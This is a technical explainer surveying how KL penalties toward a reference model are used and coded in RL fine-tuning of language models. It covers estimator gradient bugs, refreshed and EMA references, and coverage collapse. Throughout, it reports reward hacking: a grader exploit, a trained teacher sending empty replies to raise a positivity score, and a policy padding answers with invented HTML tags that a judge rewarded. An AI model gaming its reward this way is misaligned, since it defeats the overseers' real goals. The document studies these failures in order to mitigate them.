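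Nearly all of this policy's responses are only as good as the reference's. Z is also infinite for every β, however large, so the formula for the optimum doesn't apply and no best policy exists.

However, Kwa and colleagues prove that the quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero if the errors and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and if quality has no upper bound.

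To see which case is more realistic, they looked at the scores of two open reward models. Scores for ordinary chatbot text looked close to a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1 per cent of responses would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence from the reference model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Current reward models therefore seem light-tailed, but in practice errors are probably not independent of quality, and future rewards could come from sources with heavier tails.

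A bounded reward rules out this failure but not the exploit in the two-response example, which still reaches 60 per cent at β = 0.1 even though no reward exceeds 1.

### Closeness to an imitator

So far we have treated the reference as trustworthy. In practice, it is a model trained to imitate the people the developer actually trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can stay close to the reference and still be arbitrarily far from how those people behave.

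KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the people it imitates, while the policy is far from the people. Suppose that in the running example the people would never exploit the grader, but the imitator gives the exploit a probability of 1 per cent because its data don't rule it out. The KL from the people to the imitator is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent. A policy identical to the imitator has a KL of zero to the imitator but an infinite KL to the people, because it sometimes does something they never do. RL can then make the exploit more likely.

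Their main theorem is that an ideal imitator always leaves such openings. The imitator considers every computer program that could describe the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data so far, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues the reward. Both fit the data equally well, since the event hasn't occurred. The second program is longer only by the description of the event, the reward and the switch. If this takes n extra bits, the imitator has to give the second program at least 2^(−n) times the weight of the first.

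When the event occurs, an RL agent can therefore switch to near-optimal pursuit of the reward while adding only about n·ln 2 nats of KL divergence. This follows from the ln(1/p) rule, with p = 2^(−n), and the divergence is added only once, however long the agent pursues the reward. A switch that takes 20 bits to describe would add about 14 nats. The bound doesn't depend on how well the people in the training data behaved. With more data, the simplest new events stop being new, but the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly.

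No real language model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and served as the reference. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. A constant penalty had proved hard to tune. Once the agent found a good strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, but a larger penalty stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore built a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the policy.

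With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and each empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it did the same only part of the time. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's in 89 per cent of comparisons, and above the 10-nat teacher's in 85 per cent.

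A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough to make certain an event that has a 1 in 22,000 chance under the reference model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often when a student says "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but further than that from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the agent was silent at least as often, although the KL per token was lower. They conclude that developers should track the total KL.

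The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that RL can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, with only a small KL divergence from the original imitator. The theorem also requires reward-seeking behaviour to be simple to describe, which the experiment doesn't show. The experiment is also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which was discarded because the agent had learned too little.

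Their remedy is the more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. Suppose three models give the exploit probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 per cent. An average would allow 1 per cent, but the minimum is 0, so any policy that ever uses the exploit has an infinite KL from the imitator. The honest answer gets 98 per cent, and the imitator asks for help 2 per cent of the time.

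If the set contains the true demonstrator, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator, so limiting the KL from the imitator also limits the KL from the demonstrator. With suitable settings, the set contains the true demonstrator throughout with high probability.

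Requests for help become rarer over time. In a toy simulation of a travel agency, the imitator asked about 490 times in 32,768 steps, and in 20 runs it never lost a client by misjudging their tastes. That simulation had only half a million candidate models, but the full method is intractable, and no leading language model uses anything like it. An ensemble of networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because it might leave out the model that matters.

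## How the KL penalty is coded, and when its gradient is wrong

The results in the last section assume that training follows the gradient of the objective, which is the reward minus β times the KL, but much published training code follows a different gradient. The reference stays frozen as intended, but a stop-gradient is missing or in the wrong place. The penalty then either has no effect on average, has a different optimum, or pushes the policy away from the reference.

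### Estimating the KL from samples

Computing the KL exactly would require summing over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, there are about 10^5,114 responses of 1,000 tokens. Training code instead samples responses from the policy and compares their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so one pass through each model is enough to compute it.

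Let u = π₀(y)/π(y) be the reference's probability of a sampled response divided by the policy's. The two most common estimators, which take their names from a blog post by John Schulman, are

K1 = −log u

K3 = u − 1 − log u

The average of K1 over the policy's samples is the reverse KL by definition. K3 adds u − 1 to K1 and has the same average, because u averages to Σ π(y)·π₀(y)/π(y) = Σ π₀(y) = 1. The added term usually makes the estimate less noisy. It also keeps K3 from going below zero, whereas K1 is negative whenever the reference assigns the sample a higher probability than the policy does.

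Both estimators therefore get the value of the KL right on average. Their gradients are another matter.

### The two parts of the gradient

Write k(y) for either estimator. The KL is Σ π(y)·k(y), and both factors depend on the policy's weights. By the product rule, and because ∇π = π·∇log π, the gradient is

E[∇k(y)] + E[k(y)·∇log π(y)]

The left-hand term, the estimator part, describes how k changes for a response the policy has already written. The right-hand term, the sampling part, describes how the policy changes the frequency of each response. Automatic differentiation finds only the estimator part because sampled responses enter the code as fixed data.

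Programmers add the KL penalty to either the reward or the loss. If they subtract β·sg(k) from the reward, the RL algorithm multiplies it by ∇log π(y), as it does any other reward, which gives only the sampling part of the gradient. If they add β·k to the loss and differentiate it, they get only the estimator part. PPO-based RLHF code traditionally puts K1 in the reward. GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, popularized putting K3 in the loss.

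For K1, the sampling part is the whole gradient. The estimator part is the average of ∇log π(y), which equals Σ ∇π(y), and this is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. For K3, the estimator part is −Σ π₀(y)·∇log π(y), the gradient of the forward KL, so the sampling part is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient.

Suppose a response is a single token with two options. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each 0.5. Raising the first token's logit (its score before the network converts scores to probabilities) changes the log-probabilities at rates of 0.2 and −0.8. K1 is 0.470 for the first token and −0.916 for the second, so K1 in the reward gives

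0.8 · 0.470 · 0.2 + 0.2 · (−0.916) · (−0.8) = 0.222

which is also the exact gradient.

| Estimator and placement | Part of the gradient | Gradient | Effect of descending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | sampling | 0.222 | the intended pull towards the reference |
| K1 in the loss | estimator | 0 | noise |
| K3 in the loss | estimator | 0.300 | the pull of a forward KL |
| K3 in the reward | sampling | −0.078 | a push away from the reference |

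Putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction because it penalizes the second token about six times as heavily as the first (0.584 versus 0.095), even though the policy already uses the second token too rarely. K1 is negative for the second token, so it gives a bonus instead. The wrong push from K3 also grows with the policy's distance from the reference, from a gradient of −0.003 at (0.6, 0.4) to −0.44 at (0.99, 0.01).

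### K3 in the loss has a different optimum

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found these errors in several open-source projects and papers. They call using K3 in the loss a bug rather than a design choice, because its average gradient comes entirely from the u − 1 term, which was added to reduce noise. Multiplying u − 1 by 10 would leave the average value of the estimate unchanged but make the average gradient ten times as large.

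K3 in the loss still pulls the policy towards the reference, so without a reward the policy would correctly converge to it. With a reward, the optimum is β·π₀(y)/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. This differs a lot from the reference reweighted by exp(r/β).

In the earlier example, an honest answer earned 0.5 and an exploit with a probability of 1 per cent under the reference earned 1. At β = 0.5, the exploit's optimal probability is 10 per cent with the forward KL and 2.7 per cent with the reverse KL. At β = 0.1, it is 80 per cent with the forward KL and 60 per cent with the reverse. If the exploit's probability under the reference is only one in a million, its optimal probability at β = 0.1 falls to 0.015 per cent with the reverse KL but stays at 80 per cent with the forward KL. The forward KL averages over the reference's responses, so it measures only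 how much the policy lowers the probability of the honest answer. Cutting that probability to a fifth adds ln 5, or 1.6 nats, to the forward KL, however rare the exploit was under the reference.

That removes much of the reverse KL's protection against rare behaviour. The policy would still have to sample the exploit before RL could reinforce it. Real code also applies K3 to each token instead of to whole responses, and the formula doesn't cover the per-token case.

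The two penalties also treat single samples differently. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the multipliers on ∇log π(y), which are log(π/π₀) for K1 in the reward and 1 − π₀/π for K3 in the loss. When the policy overuses a response, K1's multiplier keeps growing, while K3's can't exceed 1. When the policy has almost dropped a response, K3's multiplier becomes a very large negative number. With the policy at (0.99, 0.01), a sample of the second token has a multiplier of −3.9 under K1 and −49 under K3. Most small batches will contain no such sample, but those that do will get a very large update under K3.

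How much the wrong gradient matters in practice depends on how far the policy is from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with β = 0.001. Putting K3 in the loss gave about the same reward at a given KL as using the correct gradient. In the two-token example, the gradients are close when the policy is near the reference. At (0.6, 0.4), K3 gives 0.100 and the correct gradient is 0.097.

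They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, so that the policy started far from its reference. The correct gradient steadily lowered the reverse KL, while K3 in the loss made little progress. But K3 in the loss doesn't minimize reverse KL, so this test confirms that the two gradients differ without showing which produces the better model.

### Four placements in training

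Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, measured the effect on the trained models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, with a program checking the final answers. They tried each of the four placements in the table with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Training was on-policy, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens.

With K3 in the reward, accuracy collapsed partly or completely at every β in both models. K1 in the loss was unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at every value except 0.1 for Llama, presumably because of gradient noise, which a larger β amplifies. Where it was stable, the results resembled those of training without a penalty, as expected from a gradient that averages zero. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable.

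Of the two stable placements, K1 in the reward gave the better models. The table shows its average advantage over K3 in the loss at β = 0.05, as a percentage of K3's score. The tests outside the training domain were college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Model | Mathematics | Outside the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

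The advantage is consistent, but where it is largest differs between the two models, so these figures don't support the claim that a correct gradient mainly helps generalisation. Shah and colleagues also looked for a mechanism behind the gap. They found that policies trained with K3 in the loss had a lower forward KL from the reference and that those trained with K1 in the reward produced less varied outputs, but they say neither finding explains the gap.

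Putting an estimator in both the reward and the loss restores both parts of the gradient. Shah and colleagues tried this with Qwen at β = 0.1 for 150 steps. K3 in both places beat K3 in the loss alone on every evaluation, and it did best overall outside mathematics. K1 in the reward was still best on mathematics. The comparison between the two K3 setups is better evidence against the incomplete gradient than the main comparison, because the estimator stays the same.

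These results don't show that these models needed a KL penalty. Lower values of β gave higher scores, and a third model, Qwen3-4B, did best without a penalty when the researchers trained it to predict the inputs and outputs of code.

The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the copy of the model that writes the responses lags behind the one being trained. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, with β = 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (roughly, how many updates old the responses can be). Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty. A run with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10 showed the same pattern, and K1 in the reward again gave the better final model. All four gradients are biased here because the responses no longer come from the current policy, so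 a correct gradient can't explain why two of the placements worked.

### Whole responses or single tokens

K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss differ in more than the direction of the KL. A penalty in the reward applies to the whole response, so each token's share of the gradient depends on all the tokens after it. A penalty in the loss usually applies token by token. With ρₙ as the log-ratio log(π/π₀) for token n, the multipliers of that token's ∇log π are

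whole response: ρₙ + ρₙ₊₁ + … up to the last token

single token: ρₙ

Earlier tokens drop out because a token can't affect what came before it.

Suppose the first token is A or B, and both models give each a probability of one half. After A the models agree completely, but after B they differ by 2 nats. The token-level penalty has zero gradient at the first token, because the policy already matches the reference there. The sequence-level penalty has a gradient of 0.5 · 0.5 · 2 = 0.5 with respect to B's logit, so minimizing it makes B less likely, which reduces the expected disagreement later. The token-level gradient is another semi-gradient, because it includes the effect of the weights on the next token but omits their effect on which partial responses the policy reaches.

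*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) argues that this omission is an advantage for long reasoning. If B begins a line of reasoning that the policy has recently learned to use well, a sequence-level penalty discourages the policy from starting it. Noise also grows with length. If the log-ratios of single tokens are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of 3.2 nats over 1,024 tokens and 12.6 over 16,000. At β = 0.05, the longer sum adds noise of about 0.6 to the first token's reward, when a right answer is worth 1.

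The two papers agree on the algebra but judge gradients against different KLs. Shah and colleagues call a gradient correct if it matches the gradient of the KL over whole responses, because that KL belongs to the objective whose optimum reweights the reference by exp(r/β). Zhang and Ba accept that the sequence-level KL fits this objective better, but they think the objective is wrong when responses are long and rewards are reliable. They call a gradient unbiased if it is unbiased for the KL at each token, given the text so far, so the same estimator can be unbiased in one paper and biased in the other.

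Their main evidence comes from training a Qwen model with 3 billion weights to answer questions using a search engine. Averaged over seven question sets, GRPO with token-level K3 scored 31.2 per cent, and WARP, an earlier method with a sequence-level KL, scored 10.6 per cent. WARP is a different method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL's level. Shah and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate it either, because they left out the runs that would separate the level from the direction, such as one with a token-level reverse KL in the loss.

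Tang and Munos compared the sequence-level and token-level gradients of the reverse KL in their 70-to-8-billion test. The sequence-level gradient lowered the KL faster, especially with techniques that reduce noise. This favours the sequence-level gradient when the goal is a low KL. Zhang and Ba want a high reward, and there is still no matched experiment comparing the two gradients on reward.

### Estimators with the right value and gradient

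To correct an estimator inside the loss, Zhang and Ba multiply it by π/sg(π). This ratio always equals 1, so the value doesn't change. Its gradient is ∇log π, so the product rule adds the missing sampling part. Applied to K3, which they then call K3++, it changes the gradient in the two-token example from 0.300 to 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222. Their K4 is simpler:

π/sg(π) · sg(K1)

It has the same value as K1 and the gradient that K1 gives when placed in the reward. Another estimator, K5, gives the correct value and gradient for the forward KL, when that is the intended direction.

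Schulman's remaining estimator, K2 = ½(log u)², has the opposite fault to K3. Its average in the two-token example is 0.172 instead of the true 0.193, but its gradient in the loss is the correct 0.222. Liu and colleagues prove that K2 in the loss and K1 in the reward have the same average gradient on-policy, if one treats the whole response as a single choice. Applied token by token, K2 gives only the token-level gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) joins K2's gradient to K3's value using two stop-gradients:

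K2 − sg(K2) + sg(K3)

The value matters only for monitoring, because the gradient alone changes the weights.

Zhang and Ba then replaced most of the sampling with an exact calculation. At each position, their Top-k estimator computes the KL exactly over the k most probable tokens and samples one more token to represent the rest. They compared versions with k = 32 and β = 0.001, using a moving average of the policy as the reference. On the search task, K3 scored 34.8 per cent, the Top-k reverse KL 36.4 and the Top-k forward KL 42.3, though the forward run also used half the learning rate.

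This ranking and another of Zhang and Ba's results are hard to reconcile with the view that K3's forward-KL gradient is simply a defect. The simplest version of the Top-k reverse KL has a biased gradient, which moves some probability from the top tokens to the others. They derived a term that removes this bias, then tried keeping the bias to make the outputs more varied. The score rose from 36.4 to 42.5 per cent. At least in this task, the exact reverse-KL gradient seems to have produced too little variety.

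### What large training recipes do

DeepSeek has since corrected its own recipe. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on one of its open models, multiplies K3 by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that wrote the response. With fresh responses, this ratio equals 1 and serves the same purpose as Zhang and Ba's. With older ones, it also corrects for the difference between the two policies. The report attributes noisy updates and unstable training to the original K3, mainly because it puts very large multipliers on tokens to which the policy now gives almost no probability. The correction gives the reverse KL at each token, so it changes the direction of the KL but not its level. The report doesn't include a separate test of the correction's effect.

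Ratios like this are necessary whenever training reuses old responses, but Liu and colleagues found that code with the KL in the loss commonly omits them. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weighting that each version of the KL needs and shows that GRPO's gradient is biased for its intended off-policy objective. For a sequence-level KL, the exact correction multiplies together the ratios of all the tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Weights this large make the gradient noisy, so programmers accept some bias to avoid them.

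Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models that GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use no KL penalty towards a reference, so the question of how to code it does not arise. Lambert's own team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe in an agent that works in a computer terminal but also lowered the reward, and their final recipe sets β to zero. These projects instead limit how far the policy can move from the copy that generated the responses. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps both controls, but its developers found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

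## Reference models that are refreshed or averaged during RL

A KL penalty towards the starting model suits a short training run. In a long run, the policy is supposed to move far from the starting model, and the penalty grows as it does. Developers can lower the penalty's coefficient β or drop the penalty, but they can also move the reference by refreshing it periodically or using an EMA copy of the policy. A reference that moves in either of these ways starts to behave like a target network.

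### ProRL: refreshing when progress stalls

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes ProRL, the company's recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems with checkable answers. The problems covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

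The team kept a KL penalty, at β = 0.0001, mainly to prevent entropy collapse, in which the policy settles early on a narrow set of answers. Collapse is a problem because GRPO learns little from a prompt when all the responses to it are alike. But as training went on, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. The team therefore copied a recent snapshot of the policy into the reference and cleared the optimizer's record of past gradients when validation scores fell or levelled off, rather than at fixed intervals.

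A penalty with a weight of only 0.0001 can dominate the gradient, probably because the code uses K3 in the loss, which gives each token a multiplier of 1 − π₀/π. Once the policy gives a token less than a ten-thousandth of the reference's probability, this multiplier is about −10,000 or lower. Even after weighting, a single sample of that token then affects the gradient about as much as a reward difference of 1. Refreshing the reference brings π₀/π back to about 1 for nearly all tokens.

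The first of the eight runs ended in instability and falling validation scores. The team refreshed the reference, resumed with the same settings, and the scores rose again. This is the report's clearest evidence for refreshing, although the team also cleared the optimizer state, which may have helped. Later refreshes coincided with other changes, such as new data, a penalty for responses that never end, and 32 responses per prompt instead of 16. By the end, the whole training recipe, of which refreshing was one part, had raised first-attempt accuracy by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

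### What refreshing gives up

If a phase of training converges, the policy equals its reference reweighted by exp(r/β). The next phase starts from that policy and reweights it by exp(r/β) again. After n phases the policy is proportional to

π₀(y)·exp(n·r(y)/β)

which is also the optimum of a single phase with coefficient β/n. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, spell out this equivalence.

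In the earlier example of a rare exploit that earns more than an honest answer, one phase at β = 0.5 raises the exploit's probability only from 1 to 2.7 per cent, but five phases take it to 60 per cent, just as one phase at β = 0.1 would:

| Phase | Exploit's probability | KL from the phase's reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
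| 3 | 17% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.12 | 2.09 |

A developer who monitored only the KL from the current reference would never see more than 0.12 nats. The values from all five phases add up to 0.31 nats, still a small fraction of the distance from the original model. Anyone who refreshes the reference therefore needs to keep the original model and measure the distance from it separately.

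The exploit spreads faster when K3 is used in the loss, because K3's gradient there is that of the forward KL. Each phase at β = 0.5 replaces the exploit's probability with its square root, so the probability rises from 1 per cent to 10, 32, 56, 75 and finally 87 per cent. A single phase at β = 0.1 would stop at 80 per cent, so it is no longer exactly equivalent to the five phases at β = 0.5.

Real phases often end before they converge, and then the policy moves less than this. But since a smaller β could lead to the same policy, the main reason to refresh the reference has to be how training gets there.

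### How reward can rise while the best responses disappear

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study whether RL makes good use of what the starting model can already do. They define the response coverage of a policy as

C = E[1/π(best responses)]

where the best responses to a prompt are those with the highest possible reward, and E averages over prompts. C is the average number of samples it takes to get a best response, so lower is better.

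REINFORCE, the simple policy gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, can make coverage much worse. If every response has its own logit, REINFORCE changes each logit at a rate equal to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The logit of a common response with above-average reward can therefore rise faster than that of a rare response with the highest reward.

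Suppose the best response earns 1 and has probability 17 per cent, while a good response earns 0.9 and has probability 50 per cent. The remaining 33 per cent is split equally among 330 poor responses that earn 0. The average reward is 0.62. The best response's logit rises at 0.17 · 0.38 = 0.065, and the good response's at 0.5 · 0.28 = 0.14. A response gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average logit, which is rising at 0.081. So the good response's probability grows at 5.9 per cent per unit of training time, and the best response's shrinks at 1.6 per cent. The average reward still rises, because the poor responses lose probability fastest.

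Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt and a base model that gives a best response at least one time in six. They prove that as REINFORCE approaches within ε of the highest reward, it passes through policies whose C is exponentially large in 1/√ε, even though the average reward rises throughout. They call this coverage collapse. Cutting ε to a quarter of its value doubles the exponent. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the collapse.

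Training then stalls, because a response's gradient is proportional to its probability. In the example, suppose the good response has almost all the probability and the best one has only one in a million. The best response's logit then rises at a rate of 0.000001 · 0.1, so recovery takes about ten million units of time. Sampling from the original base model would have been much easier, since 26 samples would have had a 99 per cent chance of including a best response.

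A KL penalty towards the base model adds β·log(π₀/π) to a response's reward, which favours responses that have become rarer than they were under the base model. But β has to be roughly as small as ε for the policy to get within ε of the highest reward. At β = 0.01, a response that has become a million times rarer gets a bonus of only 0.14, and the gradient multiplies this by the response's tiny probability. The penalty therefore has little noticeable effect until such responses have already lost most of their probability.

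### Strong penalties with frequent refreshes

The paper's remedy, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), is to keep β large and refresh the reference repeatedly. A large β keeps each phase's optimum close to its reference, so no response can lose much probability before the next refresh. If every phase converges exactly, the best responses never lose probability, and after n phases the average reward is within β·ln(C)/n of the maximum, where C is the base model's coverage. With C = 6 and β = 1, the gap after 100 phases is at most 0.018.

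In practice, each phase only approximately reaches its optimum, and the errors could add up. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap is still at most β·ln(2C)/n if each phase ends close enough to its optimum. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did. But the required closeness is strict. With C = 6 and 100 phases, the KL from each phase's optimum must be below about 5·10⁻⁸ nats.

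On the problem they constructed, the number of steps needed by a version of PPO with refreshes and without clipping grows roughly as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially in 1/√ε. This is a clear advantage only when ε is very small. At ε = 0.01, 1/ε³ is a million and e^(1/√ε) is about 22,000, so which method needs fewer steps depends on constants that the bounds don't specify. In a simulation of a similar problem, refreshing the reference every 100 steps reached a high reward much sooner than keeping it fixed.

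The theory treats a whole response as one action. Its bad case is a constructed problem in which every response has its own logit. The guarantees on steps and samples mostly require that the policy's features are fixed and that the reward is a linear function of those features, much like training only the last layer of a network. The theory also assumes that the reward measures what we want. In the running example, the exploit gets the highest reward, so a method that reliably finds the highest-reward responses will find the exploit.

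### An EMA reference limits speed, not distance

Zhang and Ba replace the frozen reference with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights. The idea of a moving reference goes back at least to TR-DPO, which applies it to DPO, and to WARP, which also uses an EMA.

The effect of an EMA reference is easiest to see along one direction in the space of weights. Let δ be the lag, the distance from the copy's weights to the trained ones. For small lags, the KL is about ½λδ², where λ says how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to movement in that direction. (λ is an eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix.) With step size α, reward gradient g and the EMA coefficient ρ from before, each step changes the lag to

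(ρ − αβλ)·δ + αg

The copy's movement multiplies the lag by ρ, the penalty subtracts αβλδ, and the reward adds αg. The lag settles as long as αβλ is below 1 + ρ for the largest λ. If αβλ is between ρ and 1 + ρ, the lag overshoots back and forth before it settles, and above 1 + ρ the swings grow. At the paper's settings of α = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.001, λ would have to reach about two billion for the swings to grow. This is only a rough guide, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and a constant g and λ, whereas the runs used Adam.

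The lag settles at αg/(1 − ρ + αβλ). Putting this back into the update for the trained weights gives their speed:

αg·(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + αβλ)

With a frozen reference, ρ is 1 and the speed is zero, so the policy stops where the penalty balances the reward. With ρ = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, the policy keeps moving at half its unpenalised speed for as long as the reward gradient lasts. An EMA reference therefore limits how fast the policy drifts from the original model but, like a refreshed reference, sets no lasting limit on how far. The more a change affects the outputs, the more the EMA reference slows it.

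Zhang and Ba recommend ρ = 0.99 with an update every 10 steps, which makes the copy's weights about 1,000 steps old on average. The copy needs no more memory than a frozen reference. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GRPO scored 29.7 per cent. The EMA reference alone raised the score by 4.8 points to 34.5, and adding their Top-k forward KL raised it to 45.8, a total gain of 16.1 points.

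The EMA reference's contribution is less certain in mathematics. On OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from 50.8 to 53.9 per cent. The paper attributes this to the EMA reference when discussing the results, but to both techniques together in the abstract. The proportion of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose on the mathematics tests, which is consistent with a moving reference preserving coverage. But WARP also uses a moving reference and scored poorly in the search tests, so a moving reference is not enough to make a method work.

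A refreshed reference can serve the same purpose. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) reduce the reward for a correct answer as the reasoning gets longer in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. If the policy changes too quickly, it can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. They slow the change with a KL penalty towards a reference that they refresh at regular intervals, choosing the interval and β by trial. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote responses that were 22 per cent shorter with the same accuracy of 91.1 per cent.

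### Less reward hacking with refreshes

Since refreshing loosens the tie to the original model, one might expect it to make reward hacking worse. Ackermann and colleagues found the opposite on a summarization task. They used the set-up of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model labels the data for a smaller one. The policies trained against the smaller model. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's summary to the dataset's own, in per cent:

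| Model | Before preference training | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, refreshed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

The refreshed runs normally copied the policy into the reference every 200 steps and used a much larger β. For Pythia 1B, the search covered β from 0.2 to 0.4 with refreshes and from 0.03 to 0.08 without.

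Because n phases at β have the same optimum as one phase at β/n, a run at β = 0.3 with refreshes should reach the same optimum after five phases as a run at β = 0.06 with a fixed reference. The two runs reached similar scores on the smaller reward model at about that point, but the gold reward was much higher with refreshes. Ackermann and colleagues then kept the reference fixed and lowered β to β/i in phase i, so both methods had the same optimum in every phase. This did better than a constant β, but not as well as refreshing. Their code puts the penalty in the loss, where the equivalence may be only approximate, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

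They explain this by the shape of the reward around the policy. If similar responses get very different scores, the reward model is probably wrong about some of them, so a narrow peak in reward is suspicious. Within each phase, the size of the gradient first jumped and then fell, mostly after the reward had levelled off. As it fell, random changes to the weights lowered the reward less, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. A refresh makes this flatter region the anchor for the next phase, whereas lowering β only loosens the pull towards the original model.

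On this account, it helps to keep training for a while after the reward stops rising before refreshing the reference. Longer phases did give better results, but used more compute. The supporting theory assumes continuous responses with Gaussian noise and a smooth true reward, neither of which describes language well, and it doesn't rule out broad regions where the reward model is wrong.

The advantage also didn't carry over to AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. With Qwen models of increasing size, the win rates were 17.4, 27.1 and 49.2 per cent for refreshed references and 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8 per cent for fixed ones. Penalising the size of the gradient directly, without a reference model, did best, with win rates of 18.5, 29.2 and 59.2 per cent.

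### Training without a reference

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, drops the KL penalty but still clips the probability ratio between the current policy and the copy that generated the batch of responses. Since each batch comes from a newer copy, clipping restrains each update but doesn't stop the policy from drifting far over many updates. According to Huang and colleagues' analysis, clipping limits how much a few unusual samples can distort an update, but it doesn't directly replace the KL penalty's role in optimization.

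The usual argument for dropping the penalty is that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* replies that this is often true of models without supervised fine-tuning, but that the model NVIDIA started from could already reason coherently, so it was worth staying close to.

How much a policy loses without a reference depends heavily on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, starting from 37.5 per cent accuracy. When a program checked the answers, accuracy rose to 72.9 per cent without a KL penalty and 72.4 per cent with one. When another language model of the same size judged them, accuracy fell to 1.9 per cent without a penalty and rose to 55.5 per cent with one. In a smaller model trained the same way, the responses filled with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge wrongly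 rewarded.

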